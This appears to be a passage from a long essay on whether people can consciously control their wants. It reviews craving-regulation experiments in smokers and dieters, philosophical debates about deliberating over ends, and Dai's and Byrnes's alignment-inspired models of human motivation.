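Hedy Kober and colleagues developed a task to test whether people can weaken a craving by changing what they think about. In *Regulation of craving by cognitive strategies in cigarette smokers*, they tested 20 heavy smokers, 22 people who smoked fewer than six cigarettes a day and 20 non-smokers. On each trial, participants looked at a picture of cigarettes or tempting food, thought about either how good it would feel to have the item now or the long-term harm of having it regularly, and then rated their craving. Thinking about the harm led to lower ratings.

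In 2010, Kober's team repeated the task with 21 smokers in a brain scanner. The smokers again reported less craving when they thought about long-term harm. In a statement quoted by Live Science, Kober concluded that smokers can control their cravings if someone tells them how. While the smokers thought about the harm, activity rose in parts of the prefrontal cortex involved in cognitive control and fell in the ventral striatum, which responds to rewards. The fall in the striatum statistically accounted for the link between prefrontal activity and lower craving. This suggests that thinking about the harm weakened the craving itself, though it does not prove that the prefrontal cortex caused the change.

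*Regulation of Craving* (Nickel‐Grenke, Wüllhorst and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from Dresden, replicated the main result in 68 men who smoked about 12 cigarettes a day and had not smoked for several hours. Each saw 50 pictures of cigarettes and 50 of food, and rated his craving from 1 to 5. The men reported less craving when they thought about long-term harm. The effect size, which is the average drop in craving divided by the standard deviation of the drops, was 1.78. If the drops are normally distributed, about 96% of such smokers would report less craving when thinking this way. The effect was about as large for food (1.62) as for cigarettes (1.72).

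Before the task, about half the men put an arm in ice-cold water for three minutes while an experimenter watched them for signs of distress. Nickel‐Grenke and colleagues expected this stress to make cravings harder to regulate, but it made no difference to the men's ratings. Men who strongly preferred small immediate rewards to larger delayed ones were also no worse at regulating their cravings.

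The size of the effect is hard to interpret because the men never looked at the pictures without a strategy. Imagining the pleasure of a cigarette may have increased their craving, as an earlier study of cocaine users suggests. Some of the difference between the two conditions would then reflect this increase rather than a successful reduction in craving. The men also knew which way of thinking should lower their ratings, so they may have only given the expected answers. Brain scans make this less likely, because they showed that activity in reward-related regions changed too.

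These experiments also provide little evidence about how long the reduction lasts. The men rated their craving just after each picture, and nobody followed up to see whether they smoked less. Researchers have therefore tried to turn the task into training. In *Randomized Trial of Mindfulness- and Reappraisal-Based Regulation of Craving Training*, Roos, Harp and colleagues evaluated a computer course in which daily smokers practised intensively with smoking-related pictures. Nickel‐Grenke and colleagues report that brief training of this kind has reduced snacking and the number of cigarettes people smoke a day.

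Giving up smoking for good is much harder. According to *Cue labeling reduces cigarette craving and associated neural activity*, about half of American smokers try to quit each year, but fewer than 10% abstain for six months or longer. Strategies for controlling cravings usually take practice and concentration, and nicotine withdrawal can make concentrating harder. The study therefore tested a simpler strategy, in which smokers choose words to label smoking-related cues, and found that it also reduced craving.

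### Changing the value or only the choice

The man may refuse the cigarette because it has become less attractive to him, or because its attraction has less influence on what he does. Both lead to the same refusal, so researchers have looked for the difference in the brain.

In 2009, Todd Hare and colleagues scanned the brains of 37 people who said they were dieting. The dieters rated 50 foods for taste and healthiness, then repeatedly chose between one of these foods and another they had rated neutral. The researchers compared 19 people who often turned down tasty but unhealthy food with 18 who seldom did. In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how much people wanted to eat each food. This activity reflected both taste and health in the first group, but only taste in the second. When people exercised self-control, activity also rose in the dorsolateral prefrontal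 cortex, a region involved in cognitive control.

Hare and colleagues concluded that the dorsolateral region adjusts the value signal to reflect health. On this interpretation, cake is already worth less to a successful dieter when she chooses, so she does not override a desire for it. But the study compared people who already differed, and the successful dieters may simply have cared more about health. The value signal also may not measure craving. In the study by Frömer and colleagues, this kind of activity tracked how well a product suited the current goal, not how much people liked it. A dieter's brain could therefore assign a low value to a cake she still craves.

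Later work suggests that control can also affect a choice without changing how much a person values the options. When Bernd Figner and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the lateral prefrontal cortex, people chose small immediate rewards more often, but their ratings of how attractive the rewards were did not change. The region seems to help people act on their preference for the larger reward rather than create that preference.

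In 2012, Cendri Hutcherson and colleagues found signs that people trying to control a craving change both the brain's value signals and how much each signal influences their choices. People in a scanner tried to increase or decrease their craving for various foods while deciding whether to eat them. Activity in both the ventromedial and dorsolateral regions reflected the food's value. When people tried to reduce their craving, activity fell in the dorsolateral region but not the ventromedial one, and their choices came to depend more on the dorsolateral signal. When they tried to increase it, activity rose in the ventromedial region but not the dorsolateral one, and their choices depended more on the ventromedial signal.

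These results are a reason for caution about the Dresden study. Its smokers had less ventromedial activity when they thought about long-term harm than when they thought about immediate pleasure. If smokers are like Hutcherson's participants, much of that difference could have come from trying to imagine pleasure. A condition in which people just look at the pictures would help settle this.

The experiments show that people can deliberately change how much they want something, at least for a few seconds. The goals-only and means-only views both tend to overlook this form of conscious control over how much people value a goal. The control is limited, because people reduced their craving by thinking about harms they already wanted to avoid.

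### Avoiding temptation

In a study that Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues reported in 2012, people who scored high on a questionnaire about self-control had fewer desires that conflicted with their goals, and resisted their desires less often. The 205 participants, all adults in Germany, carried devices that asked them several times a day what they desired. Over a week, they reported 7,827 desires.

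This may be because they arrange their lives to avoid temptation, but the study cannot rule out that they were born with weaker cravings. Better evidence comes from experiments by Angela Duckworth and colleagues, who randomly assigned students to different ways of keeping to their study goals. Students who removed temptations from their surroundings, for example by putting their phones out of sight, did better than those who tried to resist temptation directly. They also reported being less tempted, which partly explained the difference.

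The same pattern appears in Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could have one marshmallow immediately or two if they waited. Koi describes how some children managed to wait by singing, playing or even falling asleep. Sripada counts something as self-control only if the person makes an effort to hold back a desire while having it. On this definition, Koi points out, people who are good at self-control would use less of it than others. We could prevent this odd result by counting avoidance as self-control too, but then self-control would no longer be a single mental process.

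Committing in advance also seems to reduce the effort needed. Molly Crockett and colleagues let men choose between seeing a less attractive erotic picture immediately and waiting up to ten seconds for a better one. Sometimes the men could give up the immediate option in advance. When they did, their dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was less active than when they waited with the immediate option still available. The smoker could do something similar by asking his friends never to offer him a cigarette, or by making an if-then plan to go back inside when someone lights up.

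He first has to notice that a desire conflicts with his goals before he can use any of these strategies. Koi argues that this begins with an automatic process that people cannot switch on at will. The man might accept the cigarette in the middle of a conversation and remember only afterwards that he has given up. But he can make himself more likely to notice next time, for example by telling his friend that he has stopped smoking.

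Avoidance may prevent a craving without removing the tendency to have it. Dill and Holton distinguish a desire someone feels now from a lasting disposition to feel it when a cue appears. The disposition fades if nothing reinforces it, but one created by a drug can last for much of a rat's life. After a year away from other smokers, the man may feel that he no longer wants cigarettes, yet crave one as soon as a friend holds out a packet.

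## Whether reasoning can change what a person ultimately wants

The man who stays away from smokers may lose his craving, but he avoids them for the sake of his health, which he valued all along. In most of the control described so far, people similarly change one want because of another. It is harder to see how anyone could reason their way to wanting something new for its own sake.

Careers are a good test, because people often come to care about their work for its own sake. The philosopher David Schmidtz describes Kate, a teenager who wants to do something with her life but has no idea what. She decides that surgery would give her the career she is looking for and goes to medical school. She has various reasons for becoming a surgeon, but she also comes to pursue surgery as an end in itself.

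We can see what Kate's thinking achieved by comparing the careers that would have satisfied her beforehand with those that satisfy her afterwards. If the two sets are the same, she has only found out what she wanted. If she has ruled some careers out, she has narrowed her end. If she now wants something that would not have satisfied her before, or wants for its own sake what she used to want only as a means, her final ends have changed.

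### Why reasoning might reach only the means

In the Nicomachean Ethics, Aristotle says that people deliberate about what leads to their ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for example, takes healing for granted and deliberates about how to achieve it. Aristotle adds that virtue makes the goal right, while practical wisdom makes the things that lead to it right. On one reading, people get their ends from their character, which comes largely from upbringing and habit. Scholars still dispute whether he thought practical wisdom also helps determine ends.

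David Hume argued in 1739 that reason discovers facts and logical relations, and that no fact moves a person who doesn't care about it. Learning that surgery saves lives gives Kate a motive to become a surgeon only if she cares whether people live. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He allowed that reasoning can remove a desire based on a mistake. If Kate wants to be a surgeon because she thinks surgeons work short hours, learning their real hours may end that desire, but she will still want free time.

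Hume later added a regress argument. If you ask a man why he exercises, he will say that he wants to stay healthy. If you ask why he wants that, he will say that sickness is painful. If you then ask why he hates pain, he can give no further reason. The chain of reasons has to stop somewhere, and reasoning cannot have produced the goal at which it stops.

The same argument applies to Kate. If she reasoned her way to surgery, she must have had a reason for choosing it. If the reason was that surgery serves something she already wanted, such as helping people, then surgery is a means to that. If the reason had nothing to do with anything she wanted, it is hard to see how it could have moved her. So either surgery is not a final end for her, or she did not reach it by reasoning.

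Fehige's *Instrumentalism* (2001) defines instrumentalism as the view that people can choose means more or less rationally, but that their ends cannot be more or less rational. In *Practical Reason* (2024), Wallace and Kiesewetter ask whether the standards of practical reasoning let people criticise their ends or only their choice of means. Both concern what counts as rational, whereas the means-only view concerns what conscious thought can do. Even if no end is irrational, thinking might still change one, since a bad argument could talk Kate out of surgery as effectively as a good one.

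Fehige also explains how people can be wrong about their ends. On his account, something is dear to a person if fully picturing it would please her. A plumber's children are dear to him even while he is thinking only about a dripping tap, because picturing them happy would please him. But a drug might make a person enthusiastic about anything, and someone in a bad mood might be pleased by nothing, so Fehige suggests asking how she would feel in a calm hour, when she is sober and undisturbed. If Kate thinks she wants to be a lawyer but feels nothing when she pictures a lawyer's day, she may have been mistaken about what she wanted, in which case reflection revealed her ends without changing them.

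### Working out what an end consists in

Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argues that the Greek phrase usually translated as "means" in Aristotle covers anything that contributes to an end, including its parts. Aristotle's doctor has a definite end, but someone who wants a satisfying profession or an interesting holiday usually has only a vague idea of what she wants. Her main problem is to work out what would count as one, and only then can she ask how to get it.

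Medical school is a means to becoming a surgeon, and it ends before that career begins. Being a surgeon would itself be Kate's good career, rather than a means to one. She can therefore choose surgery for the sake of a good career and still want it for its own sake, which weakens the regress argument.

Wiggins finds support in Aristotle's remark that people's choices reveal their character better than their actions do. If people chose only means, their choices would mostly show how clever they were. The remark makes more sense if their choices also show what they think a good life is. A self-indulgent man's choices, for example, reveal his mistaken idea of a good life.

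Aurel Kolnai defended a similar view in an essay called "Deliberation Is of Ends". A means to one end usually affects other ends, so a person who weighs means is also weighing ends. If Kate compares surgery with teaching, she is comparing careers that serve different ends. Surgery would give her difficult technical work and less time for her friends, while teaching would let her watch children grow up. She has to decide how much each of these matters, and she may not have had a settled view before she compared them.

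Critics object that if the parts of a good life serve no higher end, a person has no common measure, and so no method, for settling conflicts between them. Wiggins relies on what he calls situational appreciation, an ability to see what matters most in a particular case. People do seem to have such an ability, but it is hard to tell this kind of reasoning from simply finding one option more attractive.

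Whether Kate has changed a final end depends on how definite her original want was. If her idea of a good career already ruled out everything except surgery, she has only discovered what it implied. That seems unlikely for a teenager who knew only that she wanted to do something. If teaching would have satisfied her at 16 but wouldn't now, her thinking has narrowed her end. A defender of the means-only view could reply that she still wants what she always wanted, a good career, but that goal is so vague that most of what guides her life now comes from the details she has added.

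### Making ends fit together

*Ends in deliberation* (Richardson, 2012) calls the claim that people cannot deliberate about ends the "scope obstacle", and distinguishes an analytic version from a motivational one. The analytic version holds that ends are by definition what people deliberate from, so people cannot deliberate about them. But a person can take an end for granted in one decision and question it later. Kate might assume that she wants to help people when she compares medicine with law, and later ask what kind of help she cares about.

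The motivational version is that reasoning cannot produce a new motive without drawing on an existing one. Richardson answers that people can revise an end because of how it fits with their other ends, even if it serves none of them. His dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, extends this to final ends.

His method is to specify an end, which means adding details about what it requires, when and for whom. Suppose Kate wants to be a good surgeon and a good mother, but thinks a good mother is home every evening, which a surgeon cannot promise. She could treat this as a trade-off and accept being a worse mother for the sake of her patients. Or she could reconsider what being a good mother involves, and decide that her children need her to be dependable more than they need her home every evening.

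The two solutions differ in what happens when she misses dinner. If she has made a trade-off, she has lost something she still wants. If she has specified her end differently, missing dinner is no longer a failure as long as she keeps her promises. In that case her end has changed, because an arrangement she would once have rejected now satisfies her.

This is one of the clearest ways that thinking could change a final end, but it could also be self-deception. Kate has a strong motive to decide that her children don't need her in the evenings. *Rational Deliberation of Ends* draws on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom to solve the problem of how to avoid specifying an end arbitrarily. If Kate would accept the same account of motherhood from a friend whose job she did not admire, that would be one sign that she was reasoning well.

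A defender of the means-only view could also say that Kate revised her idea of motherhood only as a means of satisfying more of her wants at once. That may well explain why she started, but it does not show that she now values being dependable only as a means to an easier life.

### Choosing an end in order to have one

Schmidtz answers the regress argument most directly, using the example of Kate, a teenager who has the goal of having goals. Schmidtz calls this a maieutic end, from the Greek word for midwifery, because a person achieves it by coming to have other ends. Kate achieves hers by deciding to become a surgeon.

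Kate's reason for adopting surgery as an end is different from her reason for pursuing it. She adopted it because she wanted something to devote herself to, but she could not get that by treating surgery as a means, because a person who operates only to have something to live for does not yet have it. Once she cares about surgery for its own sake, she no longer needs the original reason. Schmidtz thus denies the regress argument's assumption that if Kate adopts an end for the sake of something else, she must also pursue it for the sake of something else.

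If he is right, we have to separate two claims that the means-only view usually combines. The first is that reasoning always starts from something a person already wants. Kate's story supports this, because she started out wanting a career. The second is that reasoning never leads to a new final end, and her story is a counterexample. The regress argument supports only the first claim.

One worry is that choosing ends this way seems to create reasons from nothing. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) argues that if intending an end gave people a reason to take the means to it, they could create reasons for themselves by an act of will, which it calls an illegitimate form of bootstrapping. For example, it would be strange if deciding to count the blades of grass in her local park gave Kate a good reason to buy a notebook. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz describes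 a related argument that people have reason to take the means to their ends only if the ends are worth pursuing.

Schmidtz can answer that some ends are much better to have than others. Counting grass would be a poor choice for Kate because it would give her little to live for. But then she needs some idea of what is worth devoting her life to before she chooses, and we can ask where she got it.

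Wanting to have an end is also not enough to produce it, just as wanting to lose a craving doesn't remove it. Kate can decide to apply to medical school, but she cannot simply decide to love surgery. She has to put herself in a position where she might come to care, by training, meeting patients and getting better at the work. If she still doesn't care after two years, no argument about the benefits of having a vocation is likely to help.

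### Learning what is worth wanting

Elijah Millgram thinks people can learn from experience what is worth wanting. In his dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, he attributes the popularity of instrumentalism mainly to a lack of clear alternatives, and describes three. People can learn what the things they want are really like, and discover that those things are incompatible. They can use pleasure as a guide to what is worth wanting for its own sake. They can also adjust their ends through love or friendship, as when someone comes to care about a subject because it matters to a friend.

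Suppose Kate chose medicine because it was well paid. As a student on a ward, she talks to a frightened patient before an operation and is surprised by how worthwhile it feels. It feels worthwhile with other patients too. She concludes that comforting frightened people is worth doing, much as someone who has eaten several good meals at a restaurant concludes that the food there is good. Millgram calls this kind of generalisation practical induction. He argues that people need it because they keep meeting situations their existing desires did not prepare them for.

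This resembles the incentive learning described earlier, in which rats had to taste a food to learn what it was now worth to them. But Kate also draws a conclusion that applies to patients she has not met, and she can question it, for example by asking whether she enjoyed the conversations only because a senior doctor was watching.

An instrumentalist could say that Kate wanted pleasure all along and just found another way to get it. To test this, we could offer her a pill that produces the same pleasure without her comforting any patients. If she would be just as happy with the pill, comforting people was only a means. If she would refuse it because the patients would still be frightened, pleasure was her evidence that comforting them mattered, not her goal.

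On Fehige's account, comforting patients may have been dear to Kate before she tried it, because she would have been pleased if she had fully pictured it. On the ward, she would then have discovered an end she already had. But even an accurate picture might once have left her unmoved, and she might have begun to care only after meeting patients. In that case, she had only a tendency to acquire the end before the ward. Most people could probably come to love many things they do not love now, but someone who would enjoy chess if she learned it does not already have chess as a final end.

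Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, offer a formal model that shows why the two possibilities are hard to tell apart. In their model, a person's preferences depend on whichever properties of the options currently motivate her, and change when new properties become salient. In a simplified version, each property has a weight, and the value of an option is the sum of the weights of its motivating properties:

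value of an option = sum of w(P) for every motivating property P that the option has

Suppose Kate is choosing between surgery, which offers good pay and the chance to comfort patients, and teaching, which offers free evenings. Good pay has a weight of 3, free evenings 4 and comforting patients 5. If only pay and free evenings motivate her at first, teaching scores 4 and surgery 3. After her time on the ward, comforting patients motivates her too, so surgery scores 8 and teaching still scores 4.

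Her preference has reversed although none of the weights changed. A defender of the means-only view could say that the weights represent what she ultimately wants, so her ends are the same. But a weight that has no influence on her until she visits a ward is not much like a want, because it describes how she would respond if something came to matter to her. Calling that a final end would make final ends almost impossible to change by definition.

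All these accounts rely on imagined or everyday cases. They make it plausible that thinking can change final ends, but they do not measure how often it does, or how much of the change comes from thinking rather than from doing the work. Kate, for example, might have come to love surgery in the same way if her parents had chosen it for her.

### Wei Dai's model of installed values

Even if Kate seems to have reasoned her way to a new end, that end could really come from a process she is unaware of. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, each develop this idea in an account of the mind motivated by AI alignment. Dai asks what a method for extracting human preferences would yield if applied to a mind like the one he describes. Byrnes wants to understand motivation so that developers can give future AI systems good motives.

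In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009), Dai imagines an agent with two parts. The unconscious part, the "master", has health, sex, status and power as its fixed terminal values (called final ends here), but it cannot act. The conscious part, the "slave", chooses all the actions. It wants pleasure, the absence of pain, and whatever else the unconscious part has made it want. The unconscious part can reward it, punish it or rewrite its terminal values, normally without the conscious part noticing.

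For example, the unconscious part might make the conscious part obsessed with number theory, because mathematicians can gain status. Years later, it might judge that politics offers more status. The mathematician then suddenly becomes convinced that abstract mathematics is a waste of time, without knowing why.

Dai argues that the model explains why people can honestly say they love mathematics for its own sake, since the part of them that speaks does not know about the search for status. It would also explain why people can sincerely seek power for altruistic reasons and lose their altruism once they have it, and why their interests are so varied and can change for no apparent reason.

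In this model, the same want is a final end for the conscious part and a means for the agent as a whole. Dai considers whether we should therefore treat only the unconscious part's values as the agent's true preferences. One reason against this is that only conscious beings may matter morally. The conscious part is also in charge from day to day, and could act on its altruism before the unconscious part removed it. But the conscious part's values are unstable, so what the agent "really" wanted would depend on when we asked. Dai also mentions a compromise between the two parts, but says he doesn't understand the rationale for it.

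One reader objected in the comments that the unconscious part cannot switch pain off when pain serves no purpose, since otherwise torture would not hurt. Another objection was that too few people gain status from mathematics to explain how much talent goes into it, and that interests are more likely to be side effects of a general tendency to become absorbed in whatever a society encourages. Someone replied that Isaac Newton gained plenty of status, and someone else responded that he never had children.

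The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people are "slaves with dead masters", because evolution shaped the influences on what they want, but nothing in the mind now directs those influences towards a coherent goal. The influences often make little sense outside the conditions in which they evolved. If Yudkowsky is right, Kate's love of surgery may have unconscious causes without being part of anyone's plan.

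Another commenter objected that the model replaces one person with two smaller people and explains neither. The commenter also argued that it gives the conscious part too much credit, since much of what that part supposedly does, including responding to reward, happens unconsciously. They compared the conscious part to a graphics chip, which performs a special task for a computer but could not run it.

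The model is also hard to test. One reader reported giving up computer games when the "master" realised that they brought no status in the real world. Another suspected that the first had simply decided to stop. Both explanations fit the report, and introspection cannot show which is right, because in Dai's model the conscious part would not notice the difference. Dai presents it as a toy model. It is more useful for exploring what would follow if people's values came from such a source than for showing that they do.

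### Byrnes on valence and the self that wants

Byrnes also traces wants to processes outside awareness, but he does not propose a hidden agent. *Intro to brain-like AGI safety* (revised June 2026) divides the brain into two subsystems. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, learns from experience and produces thoughts. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely determined by genes and contains innate drives such as hunger and, he believes, a drive to be liked or admired.

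Each thought has a valence, which is roughly how motivating it is. When Kate thinks of becoming a surgeon, learned circuits predict what will follow, such as praise or tiredness, and estimate the thought's valence. The Steering Subsystem then accepts that estimate or replaces it with its own. If the valence is positive, the thought persists and prompts her to plan, and if it is negative, another thought replaces it. One thought can also bring up another, as in Byrnes's example, where the idea of driving to the beach is attractive until it brings the traffic to mind.

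Byrnes also uses a regress argument. If someone goes on hunger strike for freedom, we can ask why she cares about freedom and not about ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills. If the answer is that freedom leads to something else, we can ask why she cares about that. Byrnes concludes that something must simply feel good or bad, and that this feeling must come from an innate drive. He adds that MuZero, a game-playing AI system, would act randomly forever if its reward were always zero.

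The argument resembles Hume's, but when Hume asks why a person wants something, he means what she wants it for, whereas Byrnes's answer is about what caused her to want it. A want can be a final end whatever caused it. If a drive to be admired helped make the hunger striker care about freedom, it doesn't follow that she is starving herself in order to be admired. She might carry on even if nobody ever found out.

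Innate drives also don't fully determine what a person pursues. The same drive to be admired could lead Kate to surgery, teaching or a hunger strike, depending on whom she meets and what she learns. Byrnes presents the account as his own belief, not as the consensus of neuroscience. He acknowledges that the full list of human drives is unknown and that brain scans reveal almost nothing about the small groups of cells he thinks are responsible. Without a full list, it is hard to imagine a desire that would count against the theory, because researchers could always attribute it to an undiscovered drive.

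People may resist this picture because of how they think about themselves. In *The Active Self*, Byrnes suggests that people say someone "wants" a result when they can predict the result better than the steps towards it. A person watching someone drink coffee cannot predict each arm movement, but knows the cup will reach the mouth. People notice the same pattern in their own minds, where unpredictable thoughts keep leading to predictable results. They conclude that something inside them does the wanting, which Byrnes calls the Active Self. This self seems to be the original source of its wants, with no earlier cause.

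Byrnes thinks this part of people's self-model is mistaken, because nothing in the brain corresponds to the Active Self. In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* (revised July 2026), he asks readers to imagine learning that they want food only because a hormone, ghrelin, is acting on cells in the hypothalamus. They may feel the hormone is controlling them. Many people would be insulted by his next claim, that their love of justice depends on other cells, probably a centimetre or two away, which work in a similar way.

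The account also explains why some wants feel more like a person's own. For a smoker who is trying to quit, the thought of a cigarette may be attractive while the thought of himself smoking is not. Elaborate plans to smoke require him to think about himself, so he tends to think of himself smoking and drop the plan. He experiences the desire for a cigarette as an urge, and quitting as what he really wants. This is close to Frankfurt's idea of desires about desires, but both wants ultimately draw on innate drives.

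Reasoning still has a role because it determines which thoughts occur together. If Kate learns that a surgeon she admires neglects his patients, the thought of being like him may lose its appeal. Byrnes even allows that a person could consciously decide to change her innate drives through an operation on her Steering Subsystem, if the idea had a positive enough valence. But the plan would have to appeal to her existing drives, so reasoning would again start from something she already wanted.

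### Whether wants with unconscious causes are uncontrolled

If Byrnes is right, all of Kate's wants have causes she is unaware of, but she may still have some control over those wants. Her decisions also have such causes, and Byrnes argues that this does not make deciding pointless. Even if the laws of physics fixed what she would do, they would do so through her deliberation, so her decision would still depend on her thinking.

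We can therefore ask whether Kate would have wanted something different if she had learned or concluded something different. Suppose she came to love surgery through her time on the wards, would have lost interest if the work had seemed pointless, and would reconsider if she discovered that her operations did more harm than good. Then her thinking has some control over what she wants, even though she cannot explain how her brain produced the want. Her thinking would have no such control if someone had secretly given her a drug that made her love surgery whatever she learned.

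By this test, Dai's model leaves less room for conscious control than Byrnes's account does. In Dai's model, the mathematician turns to politics because it offers more status, and any reasons he finds make no difference. In Byrnes's account, what a person learns and thinks about can change the valence of her thoughts. Real people may resemble the mathematician in some of their wants and Kate in others.

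One of Dai's commenters added that a want is no less a person's own because it arose by chance. People often fall in love with someone they happened to meet, and on reflection are glad they did. Another described a boy whose love of sweets and video games will one day be replaced with adult interests by the unconscious part of his mind. If we protected his present values, he would never grow up. Someone replied that his own values had changed as he grew up, and that the child he used to be would have seen this as a disaster. The adult's approval can't settle whether the change was good, because the change produced that approval.

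Ordinary people may not think that control requires a self outside the causal order. *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* reports a study in which people read about a technology that could predict every decision from brain activity. Most did not think such predictions would rule out free will. But Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, propose that people read their own belief in undetermined choices into such stories. Participants may have assumed that the person in the story could still have done something the machine had not predicted. Either way, what most people believe about free will is weak evidence about whether Kate controls what she wants.

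*Whodunnit?* suggests that intentions and actions arise together from unconscious processes, which also predict what the person is about to do. When a prediction becomes conscious, a "self system" mistakes it for a command. On this view, when Kate thinks "I'm going to be a surgeon", she is mistaking a forecast about herself for a decision.

But a forecast can affect what it predicts. Once Kate has had the thought, she may tell her parents, turn down a place to study law and start spending her Saturdays at the hospital, where she meets the patients she will come to care about.
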